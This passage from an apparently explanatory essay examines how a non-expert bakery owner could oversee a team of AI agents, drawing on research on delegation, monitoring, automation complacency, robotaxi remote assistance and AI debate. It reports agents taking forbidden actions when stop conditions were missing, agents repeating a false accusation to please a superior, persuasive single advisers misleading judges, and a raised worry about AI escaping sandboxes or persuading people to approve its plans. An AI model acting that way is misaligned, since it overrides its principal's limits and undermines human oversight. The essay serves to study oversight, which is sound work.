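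*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) argues that ordinary software should enforce these limits, because a model can misread a limit written in prose or be persuaded to ignore it. The paper suggests that the user describe the limits in plain language, a model turn them into formal rules, and the user approve the result. It acknowledges that the user may miss a subtle mistake in the translation. The baker can check a rule such as "$3,000, premiums only, until March 1", but probably not a page of database permissions.

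The completion test reflects what Tomašev and colleagues call contract-first decomposition. An agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome. Otherwise it must split the task into smaller ones until each can be verified. The three quotes can be verified, unlike "keep costs down". A lawyer or an accountant will still have to verify some of the smaller tasks.

Sun and colleagues suggest recording four things about a stop condition: that work must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do meanwhile. In the bakery, nobody may change insurer, the landlord's written approval is missing, only he can give it, and the old policy stays in force. When they restored all four items to damaged hand-offs, the share of agents that recognised the condition rose from 6.2 to 99.2 percent, and the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2 percent to zero. In a related test, an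 explicit stop label alone also prevented every forbidden action, while naming the missing approval without the label left the rate at 73.4 percent. The tasks were artificial, but adding the word "stop" to a message takes almost no effort.

Passing every doubt to the baker unsummarised would soon exhaust her. The original wording of each doubt should instead go to whoever can settle it, under the same rules as any other escalation, and stay in the record for anyone who wants to look later. In Tomašev and colleagues' design, each agent monitors the one below it and sends a signed summary upwards, for example that a sub-task is complete with a quality score of 0.87. This summary can't replace the original wording, because the baker couldn't tell from such a score that the remaining uncertainty concerns her oven.

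South and colleagues propose recording who authorised what in a delegation token, a digital document that the user signs. It identifies the user and the agent, and can state the agent's limits and when its authority ends. They also suggest that an agent given a job should reply with its own interpretation of the limits, for the user or the delegating agent to approve before work begins.

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) shows that a signature can protect a requirement from later changes, but if an agent misreads the requirement before signing it, the signature preserves the mistake. The paper's system pairs each requirement with an exact quotation from the user's request, though the agent can still misinterpret a correct quotation. The baker should therefore read the list of requirements before the agents start work, and needs no expertise to do so.

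### Ray's model of supervisors and workers

The orchestrator also supervises the agents below it. In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, Ray (2025) uses the economic theory of incentives to study where a good supervisor is most useful.

In the model, a principal chooses the number of workers, n, and how strongly to reward them. All the workers are identical. Each one puts in resources e, such as computing time, at a cost of ½ce², so better workers have a lower c. The principal can't see what each worker puts in, only a noisy measure of the team's total:

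measured output = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ + noise

variance of the noise = G(n) × σ² / m.

Here σ² is the basic uncertainty of measurement, and G(n) grows more than proportionally with team size. The supervisor does m units of monitoring at a cost of k each, and k is lower for better supervisors. The workers and the supervisor each receive a fixed payment plus a share of measured output, and all dislike variation in their pay. The supervisor therefore has a selfish reason to monitor, because more precise measurement makes its own pay steadier.

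Ray finds that it is most profitable to match the best supervisors with the best workers. The reason is easiest to see when G(n) is proportional to n² and the principal chooses the best size for each team. Profit is then proportional to

1 / (c³k).

Suppose there are good workers with c = 1 and poor ones with c = 2, and a good supervisor with k = 1 and a poor one with k = 2. Pairing the good supervisor with the good workers and the poor supervisor with the poor ones gives a total profit of 1 + 1/16, or about 1.06. Swapping the supervisors gives 1/2 + 1/8, or about 0.63. A better supervisor multiplies a team's profit, and so raises profit more on a team whose profit is already high.

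The baker would probably do the opposite and assign her strongest checker to her weakest agent. She may well be right, because Ray's principal maximises profit from output that sells at a fixed price, whereas she is trying to avoid a few expensive mistakes. If her best agent rarely makes such mistakes, a strong checker would find few to catch in its work.

The model also assumes that a supervisor can always get a clearer view by monitoring more closely. But an orchestrator that misunderstands a tax rule in the same way as the tax agent will not find the error, however long it looks. The baker also cannot easily tell which agents are good enough to match. In one of Ma and colleagues' simulations, agents assigned contract reviews based on what the reviewers claimed about themselves. In 149 of 240 runs, they gave the work to someone other than the reviewer who had the necessary policy documents.

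Ray also finds, more usefully for the baker, that the best team size falls as output becomes harder to measure, because a smaller team reduces the noise. Ray proves this only for identical workers but expects the same direction for mixed teams. The result gives her a reason to hesitate before adding a sixth agent whose work she can't assess, even if the orchestrator has time to supervise it.

### Whether ordinary management is enough

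Businesses already use limited authority, written goals and records of approval. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that existing management techniques should mostly work for agents too. People have always delegated to others who might pursue their own interests, and organisations have learned to give employees only the access they need and to have someone review important proposals before anyone carries them out. Some of these techniques may work better on software, because a company can create a fresh copy of an agent for each task, give it only the relevant files, and delete it if the result is poor.

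Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) similarly recommends defining roles, having one agent check another's work, and giving an agent more autonomy on kinds of task it has repeatedly done well. Anthropic, which sells such agents, says that none of these patterns are new for humans.

The argument is most convincing for limited authority, because the baker doesn't need to understand insurance to keep a helper out of her bank account. But limiting an agent's authority doesn't protect her from its bad advice. A tax agent that can't spend money or file returns can still cost her thousands of dollars if it drafts a return with a mistake in it and she signs it.

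Review before action depends on whether the reviewer understands the request. The Understanding AI essay gives a first-hand account of using a coding agent that asked permission to run commands. The user often didn't understand the requests and eventually gave blanket permission for many common ones. The essay's solution is to let the agent work in a sealed-off copy of the computer and have the user judge the finished result. That suits software, but the baker can't try out a lease that way. The essay's examples of good review also involve experienced developers, engineers and lawyers, whom she would have to hire.

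Separation of duties, such as having one employee order goods and another approve the payment, relies on two people being unlikely to make the same mistake or join in the same fraud. Two agents built on the same model may fail in the same way. They may also defer to the boss, as employees do. Ma and colleagues had agents investigate an incident after someone wrongly blamed an outside supplier. The agents publicly repeated the false accusation in 1.7 percent of runs when an intern made it and 20 percent when a vice-president with power over them did. The baker should therefore avoid telling a checking agent which answer she hopes to hear.

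Audits and earned trust also require someone who can grade the work. Anthropic's teams review an agent's work by hand at first and give the agent more freedom as it proves reliable. The baker can review product descriptions this way, but she would again need the accountant to grade tax returns.

She couldn't judge a human accountant's returns either. Lay clients can rely on human experts largely because of institutions outside the client's business. An accountant has passed examinations, can lose a licence or a reputation, and may have to pay for negligent work. Tomašev and colleagues propose equivalents for agents, including certificates, signed records of past jobs, and a deposit that the agent forfeits if its work fails. They warn that an agent could build up a good record by accepting only easy jobs. A record may also mean little after the model is updated, and a deposit can only motivate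 whoever owns the money, presumably the company that supplies the agent.

One reader of the essay objected that a highly capable system might break out of its sandbox or persuade people to approve its plans. The essay's author is less worried about this because he or she doesn't expect superintelligence. But an agent wouldn't need superintelligence to persuade the baker to approve a tax position, since she has no independent way to judge its argument. Management can limit an agent's powers and keep a record of its work, but it doesn't supply the expertise that her human accountant's profession certifies.

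### Responsibility without knowledge

If the chain gives a customer wrong information, the baker will probably be held responsible, even if she never saw the message. South and colleagues explain that under the law of agency, a principal can be responsible for an agent's acts if an outsider reasonably believes the agent had authority to perform them, even if the principal never gave that authority. It is uncertain how courts will apply this doctrine to AI agents. In one case, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its online chatbot had given, and lost because the chatbot was part of the airline's own service. Such a rule is reasonable because the baker chose to use the agents and profits from the sale, and a customer who asks the web-shop agent about hazelnuts knows even less about the agents than the baker does.

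Having to pay for a mistake is different from deserving blame for it. She couldn't have recognised a misread tax rule, but she could have sent the return to an accountant, limited the agent's powers, and followed up when two agents reported different numbers of employees. If she took reasonable precautions, she may owe the tax without having done anything wrong. If she skipped the accountant to save $300, knowing that she couldn't check the return herself, she is partly to blame for her own ignorance.

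The companies that supply the agents may share responsibility. In Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, liability passes up the chain of contracts. If a helper fails, the specialist that hired it is liable to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator is liable to the user. The baker would not have to pursue a helper she had never heard of. This works only if, for each agent, a person or company with money has accepted the liability by contract.

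They also warn against using a person as a "moral crumple zone", someone who has little control over the outcome but is there to take the blame. The baker would be in this position if an agent sent her a legal clause she couldn't understand and recorded her approval. The record of who authorised what would then be evidence against her, even though it showed only that she had clicked a button.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest adding "liability firebreaks" to long delegation chains so that responsibility isn't lost. At each firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it in the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. But if the question is whether a tax deduction is lawful, the baker's approval would move the liability to her without making the return any more likely to be correct. The agent should still stop, but the return should go to an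 accountant who accepts professional responsibility for the review.

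## Experiments with operators of many robots and vehicles

An agent that stops to ask a question needs somebody with the time and attention to answer. Since the early 2000s, engineers have measured how much one person can attend to at once, often by having students supervise many simulated robots on a screen. Most of these participants had no background in robotics, so they are more like the baker than like pilots. But anyone can see that a robot has stopped in front of a wall, so we can learn from these experiments about the baker's shortage of time, but very little about her shortage of knowledge.

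### Measured fan-out

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood held races in which eight people at identical workstations searched mazes for ten targets, with cash prizes for the fastest. Each person had 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could reasonably use. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving.

The study tested three kinds of robot. The simplest drove straight towards its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The second bounced off obstacles but got stuck in dead ends, and the third planned a route around all obstacles within range of its sensors.

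| Robot | Dense maze | Sparser maze | Dense maze, small display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight and stops | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a route | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

The robot's ability made the biggest difference, multiplying fan-out by three to five. An easier maze helped the planning robot most. A smaller display, which forced people to scroll, cut fan-out by 16 to 23 percent. In another race, tripling the speed of the simplest robot lowered its fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89, so people could not keep even one robot moving all the time. Faster AI agents may also lower fan-out, because an agent that finishes a job in two minutes instead of twenty needs its next instruction sooner.

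These figures probably overstate what operators would achieve in practice. In earlier runs without prizes, some students made little effort and had a lower fan-out, although videotapes showed that they could have done better. The simulated robots also never crashed, so people had less reason to distrust them than they would have with real ones.

People often cite Olsen and Wood's study for a plateau of about 8 robots, beyond which more robots bring little benefit. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) describes it that way. Olsen and Wood drew a plateau only to illustrate a measurement method that they found too expensive to use. Their measurements ranged from below 1 to about 9, depending on the robot and the maze.

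Counting moving robots made sense in these mazes because a moving robot was always getting closer to its goal, but an AI tax agent may be busy without making progress.

*Plan or not* (2014) estimated fan-out from people who had only one robot each. Nineteen students spent 20 minutes directing a simulated robot through an office building to count disaster casualties while also solving puzzles. Some had a robot that planned the whole search and took its next step unless the student chose a different step within ten seconds. The others had a robot that waited for an order after every step. The planning robot had a fan-out of 2.30, meaning it took up about 43 percent of a student's time. The robot that waited for orders had a fan-out of 1.66 and took up about 60 percent. With only one robot per student, these estimates leave out the time and effort of switching between robots.

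The researchers also told the students, but not the robots, which doors might be blocked. Even so, students who gave orders step by step did no better than a planning robot left alone. Teams with a planning robot did better than teams without one. This is a reason for the baker to tell an agent the facts that only she knows and leave the individual steps to it, at least where the agent is good at planning them.

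### Where "8 to 12" comes from

Researchers who study robot teams often write that one person can control 8 to 12 robots. *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008) tested this in a realistic simulation of urban search and rescue. Performance improved when people went from four robots to eight but got worse from eight to twelve. Workload rose with each increase in team size, and each robot contributed less.

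In *How search and its subtasks scale in N robots*, Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009) also gave people 4, 8 or 12 robots and found the same pattern. The two papers share authors and report the result in nearly the same words, so they may not be independent evidence. Both describe their results as consistent with earlier studies suggesting a limit of 8 to 12, but Taranta and colleagues credit that range to the 2009 paper.

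Testing three team sizes can't show where the limit is, because the best team could have had any number of robots from 5 to 11. People had already begun to do worse at 12, the top of the quoted range. In addition, the range applies to direct control, in which a person tells each robot where to go, and the baker doesn't control her agents that closely.

In the 2009 experiment, some people both steered the robots and searched the camera pictures for victims, while others only steered the robots to explore the building. *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) concluded that steering limited the number of robots a person could handle, and recommended automating it and leaving people to recognise the victims. This division works because people are good at recognising victims. The baker can also hand over the steering, but she would still have to recognise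 mistakes in a lease or a tax return, which is the part she is worst at.

Changing the interface doesn't always help. *Scaling effects for synchronous vs. asynchronous video in multi-robot search* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) compared live video with an interface that let people look at pictures later. Live video made people slightly more accurate at marking where victims were, but overall performance was very similar for teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots. An earlier study had suggested that the delayed pictures relieved some of the time pressure of switching between robots. The baker may also lose little by reading routine reports in one batch, if nothing in them is urgent.

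Some of the strain comes from the number of machines alone. Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues (2024), in *From One to Many*, asked 18 people to keep up to 15 small robots inside an arena with a single button that made them all turn. The control was the same however many robots were moving, but people generally found the task harder and felt more agitated as the number rose. Time also seemed to them to pass faster with several robots than with one, which could make it harder for an overseer to notice how long she has left something unchecked.

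### Commands to groups

One person can direct far more machines by giving orders to groups. In a military field test in November 2021, Taranta and colleagues had one user direct 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The user chose a tactic, such as scanning an area from above, and software divided the area among the vehicles and controlled where each one went.

The operator had help, though. A commander set the objectives, a "swarm health engineer" watched the network and diagnosed faulty vehicles, and a field officer led a crew that launched and recovered them. Taranta and colleagues chose these roles by finding out how much responsibility one person could handle without becoming overloaded. The ratio of 174 to 1 therefore includes only the person giving the orders, whereas the bakery owner would have to do all of these jobs.

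Becker and colleagues used an online game in which players with no special training steered up to 500 simulated robots that all received the same command. The game recorded more than 11,000 sessions. Players pushing an object through a maze were fastest with about 130 robots. In another experiment, players who saw only the group's average position and spread finished faster than players who saw every robot.

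A summary works well there because the robots are interchangeable. If a few of the 130 get stuck behind a wall, the rest can still push the object. The baker's agents aren't interchangeable, and a report that the project is going well on average would be useless if her insurance had lapsed. Group commands suit the part of her work that repeats one task across many similar items, such as telling the web-shop agent to update the opening hours on ninety product pages.

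### Watching for rare failures

In the fan-out experiments, robots needed help constantly. Agents that rarely fail create a different problem, which Norman Mackworth studied for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s. He had people spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and reporting the occasional jump of twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour.

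People also watch a machine less carefully once they rely on it, which researchers call complacency. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh reported experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulator on a PC. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system checked the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. They caught about a third of the faults it missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. When they had nothing to do except watch the gauges, they caught nearly all of them.

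Both causes of complacency apply to the bakery owner. She has a shop to run while her agents work, and good agents will be right week after week. The experiment suggests that she would catch more mistakes if she set aside time only for checking. This only helps if she can judge the work, as the people in the simulator could when they read an engine gauge.

Overseers can also lose track of what their machines are doing. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris found in 1995 that people who left navigation decisions entirely to an automated system still took in the facts, but understood the situation less well than people who made the decisions themselves. Patel and Pinciroli (2019), in *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, found something similar with 28 students working in pairs with eight real robots. In one condition, the first student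 could only choose where the robots should carry an object, while the second steered individual robots to put it in place. The first student did much less and felt less involved. When both could use either kind of control, they shared the work more evenly, but the first student's workload went up.

*Plan or not* seems to contradict this, because it reports no significant loss of awareness with the planning robot, but its evidence is weak. It relied on three questionnaire items, and its printed statistics are inconsistent, since the test value corresponds to a probability of about 8 percent, not the stated 67 percent. With only 19 students, the study could easily have missed a real loss. Still, the planning robot showed its next step before taking it, which may have helped the students follow along. The baker could ask her agents to describe each step in plain language before taking it.

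An aid that directs the overseer's attention helps when it is right but can cause errors when it is wrong. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested what happens when such an aid is wrong. Students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer that told them when something needed a response. When the computer failed to mention an event, the students who had it missed the event about 41 percent of the time, while students without it missed about 3 percent of the same events. When the computer recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right.

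An aid can also make people more likely to miss a problem it wasn't designed to find. In a 1999 study by Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and Jacob Seagull, soldiers searched a simulated landscape with a display that pointed to some of the targets. They found the expected targets more easily, but were more likely to overlook an unexpected one in the same scene. An orchestrator that sends the baker a daily list of three things to check could also make the baker more likely to overlook a problem that isn't on the list.

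In a 2007 review of experiments on aids that diagnose problems, Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated that aids correct less than about 70 percent of the time were worse than no aid at all. That threshold comes from people who could usually check for themselves. The baker can't check a tax return herself, so even a mediocre aid might improve on her own judgment, but she would be less able to tell when it had failed.

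Hoque and colleagues describe a proposed aid that would model one person's preferences while she supervises 4 robots, then use that model to help her supervise 12. This makes sense if she already attends to the right robots. But an aid that learned from the baker would probably keep sending her to the web shop, because that is the work she understands.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described many of these difficulties in people who supervised industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are the hardest. The operator also gets less practice, because the machine now does the easy tasks that used to keep her skills fresh. When she has to take over, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so she needs more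 skill than before.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training that person. She also warned that the first generation of supervisors gives a misleading picture, because they could draw on their experience of running the plant by hand. Later supervisors, like the baker, have no such experience.

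She also argues that designers often choose a computer because it can make a decision faster, or from more information, than a person can. Even an expert then can't check each decision as it happens. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which requires some idea of what an acceptable result looks like.

Alarms need monitoring too, because somebody has to notice when they stop working. Bainbridge also observed that automatic controls can hide a fault by compensating for it until they no longer can, and recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. A robot that stops at a wall fails obviously, but an AI agent that has misread a tax rule produces a return with the right headings and a confidently worded summary, which looks just like a correct one. The non-expert's agents could at least make some failures obvious by leaving a figure blank when they can't find a source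 for it, rather than filling in a plausible number.

### Robotaxis that ask for help

Driverless taxis are the largest current example of many machines calling on a few people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote-assistance staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week, which works out to less than two minutes of staff time per ride, including any time spent waiting for a request. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars by October, but the current ratio is unknown without a newer staffing figure.

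Forty-three is far more than anyone managed in the mazes, mostly because the staff don't watch the cars. A car sends a question when it is unsure, for example about a path around an obstacle. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a 2026 letter that an answer usually takes seconds and that the cars resolve the vast majority of questions themselves before anyone replies. Each question goes to someone certified for that type of request, and staff retrain every six months. A car that loses its connection looks for a safe place to pull over.

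The baker's agents could follow similar rules, but she has no pool of staff to share their questions. When 70 people share the questions from 3,000 cars, someone is more likely to be free to answer than if each person had 43 cars of their own, because some cars have few questions when others have many. The baker is the only person who can answer questions about her business, and she may be serving a customer when one comes in.

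The ratio also doesn't show how hard the staff work. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report, Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often people assist their vehicles, and all seven refused to say. So nobody outside the companies can calculate these fleets' fan-out or tell how much slack the staff have.

During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars asked for human help faster than people could respond. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the surge in requests created a backlog that added to the congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counts more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, and people had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand.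 One robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, whose earlier work added waiting time to the fan-out formula, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that it shows why companies' use of remote assistance needs to be regulated.

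A staffing ratio based on ordinary days assumes that machines need help at different times. During the power cut, the cars all sent the same question at once. Waymo responded by giving them more information about outages so that they can proceed with fewer confirmations, which should help in the next power cut but not necessarily in a different emergency. The baker could face a small version of this problem if a burst pipe closed her shop. Within an hour, the insurance agent would ask about the damage, the lease agent about the landlord, the food-safety agent about the stock, and the web-shop agent about open orders. She could decide in advance which agents can wait, and tell the web-shop agent to halt new orders without asking her.

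Even a prompt answer from a trained person can do harm. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped correctly on January 12, 2026, for a school bus picking up children. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. Nobody was hurt, and the Board has not yet determined the cause.

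The car's original plan was right, but the car abandoned it after asking for help. Waymo says that its cars can reject unsafe advice, but this one followed it. The person in Michigan could have answered correctly by looking at the bus, without specialist knowledge, and video later showed that the answer was wrong. If the tax agent asks the baker whether her oven counts as an improvement to the building, she will have less information than that person had, and she may never find out if her answer was wrong.

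## Experiments with lay judges of AI arguments

When two of the baker's agents disagree about her lease, she may have only their arguments to go on, whereas the staff member in Michigan could look at the bus. Researchers have tested whether people can find the right answer from arguments alone in subjects they don't know. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it.

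### Debates about unfamiliar science

The experiment closest to the baker's situation comes from Carro and colleagues, who recruited 507 people online to judge claims on ten scientific and technical topics. Few people know much about these topics, which included exascale computers, lab-grown embryo models and mirror-image molecules. Each person saw two statements about one narrow point and chose the one that seemed right. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. According to one statement, the government banned the flights and so held back an existing market. According to the other, it paid for research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. (The ban is the true one.)

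After choosing, each person gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. In the debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for one statement over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The person then chose again. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true, and the person could ask it questions. The researchers told people not to look anything up.

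| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right at first | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Right at the end | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58, 68 | 57, 73 |

The gain from debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), while the small loss from consultancy is not. But the debate group started with an unusually low score. If everyone in it had guessed again, the average would have risen to about 50 percent. The group's final score of 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing.

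How often people switched answers is better evidence, because people who change their minds at random abandon right and wrong answers at the same rate. After a debate, 35 percent of those who had been wrong switched, compared with 11 percent of those who had been right. After consultancy, 41 percent of those who had been wrong switched, as did 44 percent of those who had been right, so the single adviser changed many minds without making people more accurate. Consultancy also raised their confidence more than debate did. The baker should be wary if a long conversation with her tax agent leaves her much surer than before.

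Her general understanding of a subject matters too. Before the narrow question, each person had answered a broad one, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. Those who got the broad question right reached 70 percent accuracy on the narrow one after the debate, while those who got it wrong improved from 20 to only 44 percent. Each subgroup had fewer than 50 people, and neither gain is statistically significant on its own. Still, if the baker has a mistaken idea of how write-offs work, a debate about one write-off may not correct it.

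In another condition, Carro and colleagues tested whether people could apply what they had learned from a debate on one point to a question about a different point in the same topic. Of the 89 people tested, 58.4 percent answered correctly. The margin of error runs from 49 to 67 percent, so they may have learned nothing that carried over, and the baker can't yet count on debates to teach her tax law.

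### What 58 percent is worth

An adviser assigned to argue for the false answer half the time is much less reliable than a good tax agent. Suppose the baker's agent is right 90 percent of the time. If she staged a debate about everything it told her and believed whichever side convinced her, her accuracy would fall from 90 percent to 58 percent. A debate makes sense only if she already has a reason to doubt the answer, such as a second agent that disagrees.

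The earlier pair of agents, each wrong 10 percent of the time with independent errors, disagree on 18 percent of questions and agree on a wrong answer to another 1 percent. The table shows how many errors remain if she settles the disagreements in different ways, assuming she is as accurate as the judges in the experiment.

| How she settles disagreements | Questions that go to the accountant | Errors left |
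|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | None | 10% |
| Judges every debate herself | None | 8.6% |
| Keeps only her most confident verdicts | 13% | 2.9% |
| Sends all of them to the accountant | 18% | 1.9% |

The non-expert does slightly better by judging the debates herself than by tossing a coin. For every 100 questions, she judges 18 debates and prevents between one and two errors.

The third row filters judgments by confidence. When Carro and colleagues pooled their debate data, 61.3 percent of all judgments were correct. Among the 28 percent of judgments with a confidence of at least 85, 75 percent were correct, which implies about 56 percent for the rest. A principal could keep the verdicts she feels sure of and pay for help with the others.

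Whether this saves money depends on how much a mistake would cost. Her confident verdicts would be wrong 25 percent of the time and the accountant's 5 percent, so asking him lowers the chance of a mistake by 20 percentage points. If he charges $300, his answer is worth buying whenever a mistake would cost more than $1,500. The tax error in the earlier ranking of checks would cost $5,000, so she should send him that question even if she feels sure.

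The filter also may not work for one person. Each participant judged a single debate, so the pattern may only mean that confident people were better judges than hesitant people. The baker needs to know whether her own confident verdicts are better than her hesitant ones, and the data can't show that. She could test this by recording her verdict and her confidence in twenty disputes, then checking whether her confident verdicts match the accountant's answers more often.

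### More judges

Voting produced the best results. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and gave more weight to confident votes. The share of groups with the right answer rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. When all votes counted equally, it rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent.

The researchers formed these groups afterwards from individual answers, so the members never met, and the result is close to what arithmetic predicts. If three independent judges are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right 65 percent of the time. A single principal can't get this benefit by judging the same debate three times, because she would bring the same misunderstandings to it. She could ask two of her employees to judge an important debate with her, but that takes three people's time and still leaves about one verdict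 in three wrong.

If she does ask them, she should collect their votes before they talk to each other. In another condition, people discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed (63.0 to 62.2 percent), but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

The same debates had mixed effects on weaker AI models, which she might prefer to use as cheap judges. Accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall could be due to chance. For Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, it fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three.

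Most of these models had far more knowledge than the human judges before the debates, probably because the facts were in their training data. On such questions, a lay person would do better to ask another model directly than to read a debate. Asking directly loses this advantage if the answer depends on information that isn't in any model's training data, such as a letter from the person's landlord.

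### The record from 2022 to 2024

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of debate between people did not significantly help others answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters see a story that the judge couldn't, and debate beat consultancy when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues got good results from AI debaters in the same kind of test, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues removed the hidden text that same year, AI judges that read a debate did not consistently beat judges that answered the question without one.

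Part of the gain from debate with hidden texts may come from debaters finding the right passage for the judge, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. That would still help a lay principal who is short of time. If the baker hasn't read her forty-page lease, two agents arguing opposite sides have good reason to quote the clauses that matter. The evidence that debate would help her is weaker if she has already found the clause but doesn't understand it.

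### Judges who already have an opinion

People often already have firm beliefs about a question they are asked to judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19. These people judged factual claims, such as the claim that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. GPT-4o acted either as the debaters or as a single adviser, with access to reference sources, and the judges could ask questions.

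Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 sessions. Consultancy left accuracy almost unchanged over another 448 sessions, at 61.4 percent before and 60.0 percent after. The advantage of debate was large for people with mainstream beliefs but not statistically significant for the sceptics.

In consultancy, where a person hears from a single adviser, advisers were more persuasive when they were right. They changed the person's mind in 75 percent of sessions where the adviser was right and the person wrong, and in 51 percent where the adviser was wrong and the person right. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 percent of consultancy sessions, compared with 9 percent of debates.

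This applies to questions on which the baker is the expert. Suppose the insurance agent insists that her oven is electric because an old form lists it that way. She knows it isn't, but a fluent agent with documents might make her doubt herself. Checking the oven would give her some protection, as would a second agent instructed to argue her side.

### As the gap in ability grows

Agents keep improving and their principal doesn't, so it matters whether debate still works when the debaters are far more capable than the judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with AI models in both roles. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, and gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater trying to mislead a judge. The judge's chance of success is then

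1 / (1 + 10^[(debater's rating − judge's rating) / 400]).

Equal ratings give 50 percent, and a judge whose rating is 400 points lower succeeds 9 percent of the time.

On a set of general-knowledge questions, more capable models were better judges but barely better at misleading a judge. If this holds for people, improving the judge helps more than weakening the debaters, which is a reason to send important debates to an accountant rather than use less capable agents.

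Engels and colleagues then modelled a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which in turn oversees an even stronger one. For debate, they estimated a 51.7 percent chance that the whole chain succeeds when the strongest model is 400 Elo points ahead of the first judge in general ability, and the chance falls as the gap grows. These figures are extrapolations from fitted lines, and they can't predict a bakery owner's accuracy because she has no Elo rating. But they give a reason to doubt that results obtained with Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-4o will hold for stronger agents.

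### One critic, one objection

Developers want to use debate to produce reward labels, the "right" or "wrong" verdicts that a model learns from during training. A weak judge that approves bad answers teaches the model to give more of them. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps such a judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. Another copy of that model read the solution and argued for or against it. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct.

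For comparison, the strong model also argued alone. Unlike the consultants in the experiments with people, it always defended an answer it had chosen itself, which makes the comparison fairer to the single adviser. The score averaged the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have approved.

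The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the pairs that didn't benefit, a review of correct verdicts found that the judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic. With one, that fell to 16 to 31 percent, as the judge started summarising the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

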